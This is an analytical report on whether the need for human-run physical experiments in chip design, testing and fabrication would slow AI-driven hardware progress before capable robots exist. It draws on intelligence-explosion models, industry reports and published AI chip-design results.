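# Physical Experiments as a Limit on AI-Driven Chip Progress Before Capable Robots

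## Why might AI that designs chips still need people to run its experiments?

Developing a computer chip takes both cognitive labour and physical experiments. Cognitive labour, such as designing circuits, planning tests and analysing data, is work a person could do remotely on a computer. Physical experiments, unlike simulations, need real materials, equipment, finished chips or wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips). AI is taking over more of the cognitive labour, but machines that can do the hands-on work of a laboratory or chip factory lag behind. If this continues, the speed at which people can run experiments may limit hardware progress, meaning growth in computing performance per dollar. Performance per dollar is usually measured in FLOP/$, where a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation.

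The argument has three steps:

1. AI automates the thinking in chip development before any machine can do the hands-on work.
2. Better chips still depend on physical experiments, and people still have to run them.
3. The supply of such people then limits hardware progress, however much thinking AI adds.

This argument draws on research on AI feedback loops, growth economics, semiconductor engineering and laboratory automation. No single paper makes the whole argument, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

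An experimenter is a person who does the hands-on work that a physical experiment needs, such as a technician, a process engineer or an equipment engineer. A capable robot is one that can do this work without people. This is a lower bar than the one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. That paper concerns robot factories that build more and better robot factories. A robot that could replace a worn seal in an etching machine would help chip research even if it could never help to build another robot. In a stall, hardware progress slows to the rate that the supply of experiments allows, but need not stop.

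### How well the steps hold up

The first step has the most support. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI to take over AI companies' own research before most other work, because that research is mainly digital and offers many clear measures of success. They cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI did 1% of its research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August with only broad human supervision. These figures concern software, so they don't show how much chip design, a different trade that is also digital, AI can do without physical tests.

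An engineer who builds AI tools at a Samsung chip factory in the United States explains in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that a wafer goes through thousands of process steps, which interact in ways that no existing model fully captures. A changed setting at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Some failures appear only once a factory runs a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse the defects far faster than people do, but the factory has to make the wafers first, and a single wafer can take months.

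It is less clear how much of this work needs human hands. According to the same engineer, leading-edge factories already run automatically, except that people maintain and repair the equipment. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) says plants employ a substantial number of people with engineering training, because each process takes expertise to operate and combining the processes takes more. But much of those engineers' work is cognitive, so a headcount overstates how many people physically run experiments, possibly by a lot.

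The third step is the most doubtful. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the general case for it. In its scenario, the inability to act in the physical world soon limits digital scientists, and robotics becomes the most profitable activity. This argument is about science in general and includes no figures for chips. The Samsung engineer disagrees about chip factories. Entry-level technicians can train in eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years, so money and better teaching should fix a shortage of technicians. The supply of equipment, the construction of factories and the time that physical processes take would limit progress instead. On this view, even AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed, with humanoid robots to help, would raise the growth of advanced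 chip capacity only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%.

The engineer says that estimate is a guess, and it concerns how many chips factories produce, not research. In research, a technician with ten weeks of training probably cannot replace someone who has spent years getting new processes to work. Still, the objection is serious. If people are quick to train and machines are slow to build, machines may be the scarce input in physical experiments.

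### The firms and what their research produces

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, divides the companies that produce processor chips into three types. "Fabless" firms design and sell chips but own no factories, foundries manufacture chips for them under contract, and integrated device manufacturers both design and manufacture chips. Equipment makers such as ASML, a Dutch company, supply the machines.

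NVIDIA, the best-known designer of AI chips, produces chip architectures, networking hardware, whole data-centre systems and a large body of software. More than half of its engineers work on software, according to its annual report. The company spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, *Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2026). Spending has kept rising, reaching $6.3 billion in the three months to late April, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Most of the output of this research is information, which NVIDIA can send to a manufacturer as a file.

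TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, does a different kind of research. Its product is a manufacturing process, and its research is process development, which means finding and tuning the steps that turn a wafer into working chips. In 2025 TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process and continued work on two successors, A16 and A14. For A14, TSMC describes setting up a baseline process, improving the performance of transistors and wiring, and "yield learning", which means finding out why chips fail and raising the share that work. The 2-nanometre process also went through reliability qualification, which tests whether chips will last. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion on research and development in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue.

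ASML's research produces lithography machines. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and a newer version, High NA EUV, can print even finer ones. ASML worked for almost ten years before it delivered the first of its EXE:5200B machines in full specification to a customer. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA systems, and ASML was still qualifying the technology for high-volume manufacturing. The company's research budget was €4.7 billion.

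Engineers can check much of a circuit design on a computer, but they can confirm that a manufacturing process or lithography machine works only by producing good wafers. Research budgets are a weaker guide to how much chip research is hands-on. NVIDIA's budget exceeds those of TSMC and ASML combined at 2025 exchange rates, but it covers a great deal of software, and none of the three companies' totals separates cognitive labour from hands-on work.

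### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, March 2025) is the clearest statement of the idea that AI might speed up progress in its own hardware. The essay distinguishes three loops through which better AI could lead to even better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other techniques, which makes AI more capable. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. The central example is AI that does all the cognitive research work at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and similar firms. Better chips make it possible to train better AI and run more copies of it, which then work on improving chips further. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

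Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although improving an existing one takes much less. In the chip technology loop, factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but fitting new manufacturing technology into a factory takes months. Printing enough of the new chips to matter takes even longer. Matching the existing stock would take an estimated year, based on NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every twelve months. The chip production loop is slowest because a new factory takes years to build.

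Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and because AI companies can observe their own employees doing it and generate the training data themselves. The short delay also gives them a reason to start there. Chip technology should come later because the tasks are more varied and data is hard to get, since much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI. Hardware experiments also take place in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback on its work. Chip production comes last because it involves physical tasks all along the supply chain and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

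These arguments are based on the nature of the work and have little data behind them. The progress that Chan and colleagues report in AI research fits the prediction about software, but it provides little evidence about the gap between the other two loops, which is when experimenters would matter most.

### Where the experiments went

Davidson and colleagues define chip technology as cognitive work and call it virtual. They also describe an "AI-technology intelligence explosion", in which the software and chip technology loops together drive rapid progress without any physical automation. Both claims are in tension with their argument that chip technology comes after software partly because chip experiments are physical.

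The two positions are compatible if people keep running the experiments, but then progress depends partly on how fast those people work. The delays listed for chip technology cover fitting a finished technology into a factory and printing the chips, but not the experiments that lead up to the technology. The companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), includes physical labour only in the chip production loop. For the chip technology loop, it counts only cognitive inputs, assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of all inputs to hardware research, and gives a roughly 65% chance that this loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. Experimenters' work is presumably part of the other 40%. Growth models would have to address whether a fixed supply of that work would hold back the rest.

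Davidson and colleagues argue in an appendix that the slower parts of chip technology need not set the pace of progress. They divide the technology, from fastest to slowest, into chip design, research on equipment like ASML's, which someone must build and install before it can print chips, and basic materials science. They say AI progress from the fast parts will bring innovations that shorten the other delays, and that the slower parts often contribute little. This argument is more convincing for materials science than for equipment, because they count ASML's research among the larger sources of progress, and High NA EUV took a decade.

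One useful way to think about such delays is generation time, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) as the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. He lists new chipmaking tools and processes separately from new designs for existing processes. He also describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI does all the research, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord does not think this could happen in practice, partly because there are limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips, especially by a novel method.

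Suppose that one year of the model's original two-year doubling time goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up (an illustrative split, not Ord's). Successive doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year, so computing speed doubles only twice in the first four years. This result assumes that each round brings exactly one doubling. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each round brings a large enough improvement.

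The supply of experiments depends on how long each one takes and how many can run at once. The duration sets a minimum generation time, while the number affects how much researchers learn in each round. More experimenters would allow more experiments to run at once, and would shorten those in which wafers wait for a technician. Neither more experimenters nor capable robots would shorten an experiment whose wafers need months of processing.

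### Limits that are easy to confuse with this one

A shortage of chip factories limits how many chips the world can make, while hardware progress concerns how much computing a dollar buys, and the two do not always move together. ASML reports that demand for AI servers exceeded supply in 2025 and that memory prices ended the year at levels not seen for at least a decade. High prices temporarily reduce performance per dollar, even if research continues as before. However, process development needs some wafers and machines that a manufacturer could otherwise use for production.

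AI researchers also run experiments, but on computers, so a shortage of computing power affects the software loop. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The main lesson was that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, though Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Technicians can't relieve that shortage directly, but better chips can, so a stall in hardware progress would make it worse.

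Regulation can slow any of the loops, and Davidson and colleagues leave it out of their probability estimates. Export controls are the obvious example for chips. In January 2025, the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more chipmaking equipment, mainly measurement and inspection systems. Such a rule can keep a laboratory from getting a tool no matter how many experimenters it employs, and a government could lift the rule without any advance in robotics.

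## How much of chip design can AI do without a physical experiment?

AI can do most steps of chip design without a physical experiment, because the work happens on computers and software can score the results. By late 2026, AI agents had taken a small processor from a one-page description to a finished layout, and AI had improved circuits in large commercial chips. But software checks still miss many flaws, and most designs are manufactured at least twice before they are ready for production.

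Design starts from a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and how much power and space it may use. The work then has five steps:

1. Architects choose the chip's main parts and decide how data moves between them.
2. Engineers describe the logic in code, known as RTL (register-transfer level) code, which states what the circuit does at each tick of its clock.
3. Verification engineers check that the logic does what the specification asks.
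4. Layout engineers and their software turn the logic into positions for transistors and wires.
5. Final checks, or "sign-off", compare the layout with the logic and with the factory's rules.

At tape-out, the company sends the layout file to a manufacturer. In practice the steps overlap, and a failure at a late step can require redoing an early one.

MLSysBook's *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a chapter of an online Harvard textbook, argues that trustworthy feedback is the scarce input in chip design, because new ideas are easy to generate but rejecting the bad ones takes a lot of time and resources. A team can safely leave a task to AI only if it has a reliable way to reject bad results. How much AI can do at each step therefore depends largely on how well software can detect a bad design.

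### Architecture and logic

Chip architects test ideas on simulators, which estimate how a proposed chip would run sample programs. Simulators are quick because they leave out most of the circuit's detail, so they are better at ranking similar designs than at predicting a real chip's speed or power use.

ArchAgent, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a language model to write rules for what data a processor should discard when its cache, a small, fast memory, is full. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, ArchAgent took two days to find a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3%, measured in instructions per clock cycle on samples of Google's workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. These results fit the idea that AI gains most where people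 have done the least work, though the two tests also differ in other ways. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said that people still came up with the high-level ideas and the language model worked out the details.

A whole new architecture is harder to score. The start-up Architect Labs used AI agents to design Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the agents began with a 141-page description. The company deleted it once it had the first logic code, because many of the numbers were far from physically possible. An early software estimate put the clock speed at 800 MHz, but the finished layout reached only 500 MHz, also according to software.

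Software is much more reliable for small changes to existing logic. An equivalence checker can prove that a rewritten circuit matches the old one's output for every input, and other tools estimate its area, speed and power. AI has its best results on these changes. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an account of a March 2026 talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, describes a system called PrefixRL that designs arithmetic circuits by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). One of its 64-bit adders takes up 25% less area than one produced by standard design tools.

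OpenAI has used its language models on Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. It estimates that their changes cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the unit that handles parallel calculations and 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. The changes worked in the manufactured chip. OpenAI's models also improved parts of AMD's main GPU design by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area, which OpenAI describes as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of these changes in a design that it sent for manufacture. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and its figures cover only selected blocks, but the AMD gains are impressive because AMD's engineers had already optimised those blocks heavily.

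OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors show how a software score can mislead. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI says this may be partly because the models left out features, such as performance counters, that did little for the score. The test also estimated clock speed before there was a layout, and the same kind of estimate was too high for Frostbite.

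### Layout and final checks

Layout software calculates how long signals take to travel, how much power the circuit draws and whether the shapes obey the foundry's rules. It relies on the foundry's transistor and wire models, which come from measurements on real wafers. So even a layout that AI completes entirely on a computer depends on earlier physical experiments. The models are less reliable for a new process than for one that has been in production for years.

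AlphaChip, the best-known use of AI at this step, is a Google DeepMind system that uses reinforcement learning to arrange a chip's large blocks. Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in 2021 and reported that within hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Critics, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, argued that the paper had not compared the method fairly with existing ones. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that an older optimisation technique and a commercial tool often did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method depends on and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum in 2024.

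Google used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips. This shows the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that the method was better than the best alternative. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google has shared little detail about AlphaChip's progress since 2024. Commercial tools now use the general approach. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, says customers have used its DSO.ai tool for more than 100 production tape-outs, with up to 25% lower power use.

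NVIDIA uses AI for a smaller layout task, redrawing 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells for each new manufacturing process. Standard cells are the small building blocks from which engineers assemble larger circuits. Redrawing them used to take eight engineers about ten months. A system called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and Dally says the results match or beat the human versions. Such automation shortens the time between when a new process arrives and when the first designs use it, but the foundry has to develop the process first.

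Language-model agents have made less progress with layout than with logic. *AgenticPD* (2026) notes that the main vendors of design software now sell agents, but that these agents still mostly handle design and verification and run other tools.

Final checks are the most mechanical part of the design flow. Software can very reliably confirm that a layout matches its logic and follows the foundry's geometric rules. It can also calculate whether signals arrive on time at various temperatures and voltages. A layout that passes every check can still fail because the specification was wrong or the foundry's models don't capture some physical effect.

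### Which AI-designed chips exist?

Only a few of the chips that AI helped design have been manufactured and tested. Among the main examples, AI did the most work on designs that nobody has manufactured yet.

| Design | What AI did | Furthest test by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| QTCore-C1 (2023) | Wrote the logic of a very small processor in conversation with a researcher | Working chip |
| VerCore (2026) | Went from a 219-word description to a finished layout | Simulation |
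| Redwood (2026) | Wrote and checked the logic and firmware from a human specification | Reprogrammable chip |
| Frostbite (2026) | Chose the architecture, then wrote and checked the logic | Simulation of a finished layout |
| Jalapeño (2026) | Improved circuits and helped with verification in a human architecture | Working chip |

A researcher at New York University used GPT-4 to write all of the logic for a chip called QTCore-C1. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated* describes it as an 8-bit helper for a larger processor. Its public demonstration was a display of Christmas lights. The chip showed that AI-written logic could work in silicon, but only for a trivial design.

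*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the AI system that designed the VerCore processor, producing several versions in 12 hours. The processor had a clock speed of 1.48 GHz and a benchmark score similar to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (Kundu) points out that the layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. No factory runs that exact process, so the clock speed is a prediction for a hypothetical factory. The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports an AI accelerator that took 80 hours to design. It says the first system was weak at architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification, and that new models from April 2026 brought major improvements in all three areas.

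Redwood is an AI accelerator from Architect Labs that runs on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. Running a design on an FPGA is a physical test, but it needs no new wafer, so it is a cheap way to find faults in the logic. The Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the whole design took less than two weeks and that the first version the AI agents moved to the FPGA showed no errors. It produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) a second at 250 MHz, while NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28 at 1,020 MHz.

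Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would produce 49 tokens a second, with 3.4 times the Jetson's performance per watt. The projected speed equals the FPGA result scaled up to the Jetson's clock speed, so it assumes that the real chip would run about four times as fast as the FPGA and that memory would keep up. Frostbite's drop from 800 to 500 MHz is a reason for doubt. Architect Labs is preparing a version for TSMC to manufacture, which will test the projection.

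OpenAI's Jalapeño is the strongest evidence from a large chip. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratory and ran their own benchmarks on the chip, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team, which is still very fast. It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI, because Broadcom also helped. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing physical chips before putting them to use, so AI had not removed that step.

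### Why verification takes so long

Engineers can't test every situation a chip might encounter. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A whole chip also has memory, so its response depends on earlier inputs too. Engineers therefore simulate a sample of cases and measure coverage, the share of the design's code and of the planned situations that their tests have reached. Formal verification can prove that a property holds in every case, but someone has to think of the property first, and the proofs become impractical for very large designs.

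The checks are also slow. Zalcberg, in *AI tools*, writes that a programmer often learns within seconds whether new code works, while a chip simulation might run overnight and a timing check might take half a day. An AI agent that learns from its mistakes can therefore make far fewer attempts at chip design in the same time. Zalcberg adds that AI has much less chip code to learn from, because companies keep theirs secret, and that "good enough" is not acceptable, because a mistake in a finished chip costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay. Better models and faster computers should ease some of these problems, and none of them requires an experimenter to solve.

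Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey engineers about chip verification every two years. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) from Verification Academy, a Siemens training site, covers 604 participants, including 320 who work on custom chips. It reports that verification takes up an average of 49% of the time on custom-chip projects. Only 5% of the custom-chip participants, down from 14.4% in 2024, reported "first-silicon success", meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production.

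According to Siemens, the rate was about 30% for two decades and 24% in 2022. The older figures are not fully comparable because in 2024 the survey changed how it recruits participants, as Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains. The fall from 14.4% to 5% does not have this problem, but it rests on few successes, since 5% of 320 participants is 16.

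When a chip needs a second version, or "respin", engineers can often still run software on the flawed first one and learn from it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Synopsys executive says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The first chip is therefore partly an experiment for these companies.

### What the software checks miss

Logic errors remain a major cause of respins. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing as causes, and says the survey does not identify a single reason for the fall in first-silicon success. According to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, logic errors were stable or declining as a cause in the 2024 survey, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising.

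These causes differ in how much AI could help without physical experiments. Logic errors are in the code before manufacture, as are many security flaws and misunderstood specifications, so better tests could find them then. AI that writes more tests, runs them constantly and finds contradictions in specifications should prevent a large share of these respins. Problems with yield, reliability and some kinds of power use depend on how real materials behave. AI can find these in advance only if its models of the manufacturing process are accurate, which requires physical measurements.

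Many failures also arise from interactions between parts that work separately. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail under real conditions even when each block is correct, coverage is complete and formal proofs pass. A more detailed simulation of the whole system could catch some of these failures, but a manufactured chip can run more of its real software in an hour than such a simulation could in years. Engineers would therefore still want early chips even if their simulations were perfectly accurate.

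AI has not yet reversed the decline. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they use AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% said they have integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning, and many of the chips covered must have been in development before the strongest agents appeared, so the results are weak evidence of what AI could do for verification in 2027.

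### A forecast based on closed loops

The forecasting company FutureSearch expects AI to do better in chip design than in most other sciences. Its late-2026 *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* is about Discovery Loop, a company that Jeff Dean and three other Google researchers founded to automate research. FutureSearch gives Discovery Loop a 21% chance of an independently recognised breakthrough in chip design by the end of 2028 if it chooses that as its main field by mid-2027. The equivalent figures are 17% for cybersecurity, 9% for fusion energy and 7% for medicines.

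FutureSearch reasons that AI makes fast progress when the experimental loop is closed, meaning that the system can propose an idea, test it and see the result without waiting for the physical world. It bases this on Google DeepMind's record. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had more than 100,000 known structures to learn from and a regular contest to measure its success. By contrast, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop medicines, started in 2021 and did not reach clinical trials until 2026. Chip design ranks highest mainly because of AlphaChip.

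FutureSearch warns that these percentages assume Discovery Loop chose the field itself. The company would choose a field only if its early experiments there went well, so all the percentages are higher than they would be if someone had assigned it the field. FutureSearch thinks this effect is smallest for chip design, the natural choice for these founders. The percentages for medicines and fusion stay below 10% even with this effect.

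The ranking is more convincing than the exact numbers. AlphaChip is weak evidence for the 21%, given the dispute over whether it beats other methods. AlphaFold had a closed loop only because laboratories had spent decades working out protein structures by experiment. Chip design software similarly relies on a foundry's past measurements. AI can work quickly on designs those measurements cover, but a new transistor or material would need new measurements.

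### How far could design alone go?

Past progress gives a rough idea of how much it would matter if manufacturing processes stopped improving and AI could only design better chips for the existing ones. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally said that the AI performance of a single NVIDIA chip had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping calculations that involve zeros, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. By his count, manufacturing contributed about 1.3 of the roughly ten doublings in performance.

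That probably understates the role of manufacturing. The newest chip in Dally's comparison has about 80 billion transistors and the oldest about 7 billion, and many of the design improvements needed the extra transistors. Counting the whole increase as a manufacturing gain raises manufacturing's share to about 3.5 of the ten doublings, although part of the increase came from making the chip larger. Both splits measure performance per chip, and the newer chip costs much more, so neither measures progress per dollar.

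Even so, design seems to have contributed more than half of the gain. This supports the argument by Davidson and colleagues that fast progress in chip design could matter more than slow progress elsewhere. But some of the largest design gains can't be repeated. Much of the factor of 16 came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, and Jalapeño already has circuits for 4-bit numbers, which leaves few bits to remove.

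AI's improvements to finished designs have been smaller. Doubling performance would take between five and six successive gains of 14%, and each one should be harder to find than the last. Savings in arithmetic circuits are also smaller as a share of the whole chip, because memory and wiring take up much of the space.

New architectures could bring more. In simulation, Frostbite had 3.83 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core of similar size, which the company does not name, on workloads that its designers had held back for the final test. But this is weak evidence about AI chips, which are already highly specialised. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years. Their plan combines better AI models with new hardware, including dense stacks of memory and computing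 circuits, so manufacturers would have to develop new processes to reach the target.

Intel's history suggests that design improvements can sustain chip progress for a while when new manufacturing processes are slow to arrive. The company used to alternate between moving a known design to a new process and introducing a new design on a proven process, which separated the risks of a new design from those of a new process. According to MLSysBook, when new processes began to take longer, Intel added a stage for improving its products on the existing process.

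Better design alone could plausibly deliver a gain of two to four times for AI chips on an existing process. This is a rough judgement, since none of the figures above measures it directly, and a truly new architecture could exceed it. AI might find these gains much faster than people would. But software checks become less reliable as a design departs further from earlier ones, so the largest gains would probably require several rounds of manufactured chips and people to test them.

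## What does a physical experiment in chip development involve, and which parts need people?

Chip development relies on four main kinds of physical experiment: testing a new chip after manufacture, tuning a step of the manufacturing process, trying a new material or transistor, and developing a new machine. All four need people for some of the hands-on work. But wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting for machines, so more experimenters would speed up only some parts of an experiment.

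### Testing a new chip

After tape-out, the manufacturer makes a set of photomasks, the stencils through which a lithography machine prints each layer of the circuit. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) put the cost of a set at more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre process and projected that it would approach $40 million at 3 nanometres. The factory then makes the first wafers, which are cut into chips and packaged. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Begins Testing its First in-house AI Training Chip*, this whole stage typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, with no guarantee that the chip will work. Republic World (2025) reports that a customer can get its chips sooner by paying substantially more, so part of the delay is time spent waiting in a queue.

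Designing a chip costs more than this first round of manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a consultancy's breakdown for a fairly large chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. SemiAnalysis considers other published estimates of design costs far too high, and says start-ups it worked with created 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million in total. In both cases, most of the money seems to pay for cognitive labour. If AI made that labour much cheaper, masks and wafers would make up a larger share of the cost.

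The physical stage can take longer than the design, even when the chip works. Jalapeño's nine-month design phase ended with its tape-out, which Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates to November 2025. In late June 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that samples were running language models in its laboratory at the intended speed and power. It planned to start deploying the chip at the end of the year, but expected only a limited number of systems by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

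That makes about 13 months from tape-out to first deployment, and 22 months in total. If AI had cut the design time from nine months to one, the total would still have been 14 months. Experiments took only part of the 13 months, because OpenAI and its partners also had to build servers and prepare for volume production.

Testing a finished chip takes little manual work once the equipment is in place. Someone has to mount the chip on a circuit board and connect it to power, cooling and measuring instruments. After that, many tests involve running software and recording results, which AI can do over a network. Republic World's *'We Made a Chip, and It Is Fast'* reports that the Jalapeño chip, rated at 700 watts, drew no more than 550 watts on the tested workloads. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three more language models running well on the chip within two months.

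A faulty chip takes much longer. Intel first powered on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020 and had made twelve versions by mid-2022, according to SemiAnalysis. Each revision takes a few months because it needs at least some new masks, another run through the factory and new packaging. SemiAnalysis blames the delays mainly on Intel's checks on the design, and says NVIDIA often finishes this stage in less than a year.

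### Tuning a process step

In process development, engineers learn by repeatedly planning an experiment, running it, measuring the result and choosing the next. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the American equipment maker Lam Research, describes this cycle for etching, which removes material from a wafer. In its example, a machine uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Engineers look for a "recipe", a combination of pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and other settings that gives the hole the right shape.

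One learning cycle goes roughly like this:

1. An engineer chooses one or more recipes, usually changing only one or two settings at a time.
2. The factory prepares test wafers with the film and pattern that the etching machine would meet in production.
3. The machine etches the wafers.
4. Instruments measure the result, such as the width of the hole at the top.
5. A technician or a machine cuts through a sample, and an electron microscope takes an image of the hole from the side.
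6. Engineers work out why the hole missed its target. It might be too shallow or bulge in the middle, for example, and each fault can have several causes.
7. They decide whether to try another recipe, change an earlier manufacturing step or stop.

Kanarik and colleagues estimate from actual costs that testing each recipe costs about $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and that running the machine costs another $1,000 per batch of recipes. They had six process engineers compete to find a good recipe at the lowest cost. They used a simulator calibrated with existing data because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison.

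The winner spent $105,000, which pays for 21 learning cycles and 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch. That is close to the hundred or so combinations that engineers typically test, out of potentially many trillions. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, so guessing would take about 33,000 attempts on average. The game did not measure time, but if each cycle took two working days, 21 cycles would take about two months.

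This is the cost of a single step, and an advanced process has hundreds. Factories usually move wafers in lots of 25. At the game's prices, giving each wafer in a lot a different recipe would cost $26,000. Foundries don't publish the cost of running a development lot through the whole process, but it must be many times higher, because every wafer also takes up time on all the other machines.

Because the steps interact, engineers also need some of these full-length runs. EmbeddedRelated quotes a 2021 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, that a wafer goes through up to 1,400 steps. Factory time averaged about 12 weeks, but advanced processes could take 14 to 20, and packaging and testing could add another six. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process.

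When each run takes 120 days, a team that waited for every result before starting the next run would complete only three full-length learning cycles a year. In practice, teams start new lots before the earlier ones finish. This gives them more data, but they can't apply what they learn at the end of one run to wafers that have already passed the relevant step.

Engineers can often avoid a full-length run by using a short loop, which takes wafers through only the steps they want to study. Testing one etching recipe might then take only days. Measuring how many finished chips work, or how long they last, still requires complete chips.

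### New materials, transistors and machines

A new material, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern from a mask, can require engineers to retune several steps at once. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* explains that the coating's chemistry limits which process settings can work, and the process limits how thick or volatile the liquid can be. If no setting works, chemists have to make a new version of the material. AI can suggest molecules, but someone still has to make and purify the material before a machine can coat a wafer with it.

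A new transistor needs many materials and process steps to work together. Heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* says that the first test runs usually involve small chips with simple SRAM cells. SRAM is memory made of many copies of one small circuit, so faults are easy to locate. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, got successful results from 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after starting its first lot.

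The 12 days were the last part of a much longer project. Rapidus based its process on one that IBM announced in 2021, and it plans to start mass production in 2027. Rapidus spent much of the time in between building a factory. Still, the result shows that a well-prepared team can test a transistor much faster than it can make a complete chip, presumably because the test can leave out most of the wiring.

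Developing a new machine probably takes the most hands-on work of the four. Engineers can simulate a lithography scanner's mirrors, light source and moving parts, but they have to build and align the real components to find out whether these work together. A failed test may require a new part, which a supplier has to make and a technician has to fit. ASML worked on High NA EUV for a decade, although it doesn't say how much of that time went on physical tests.

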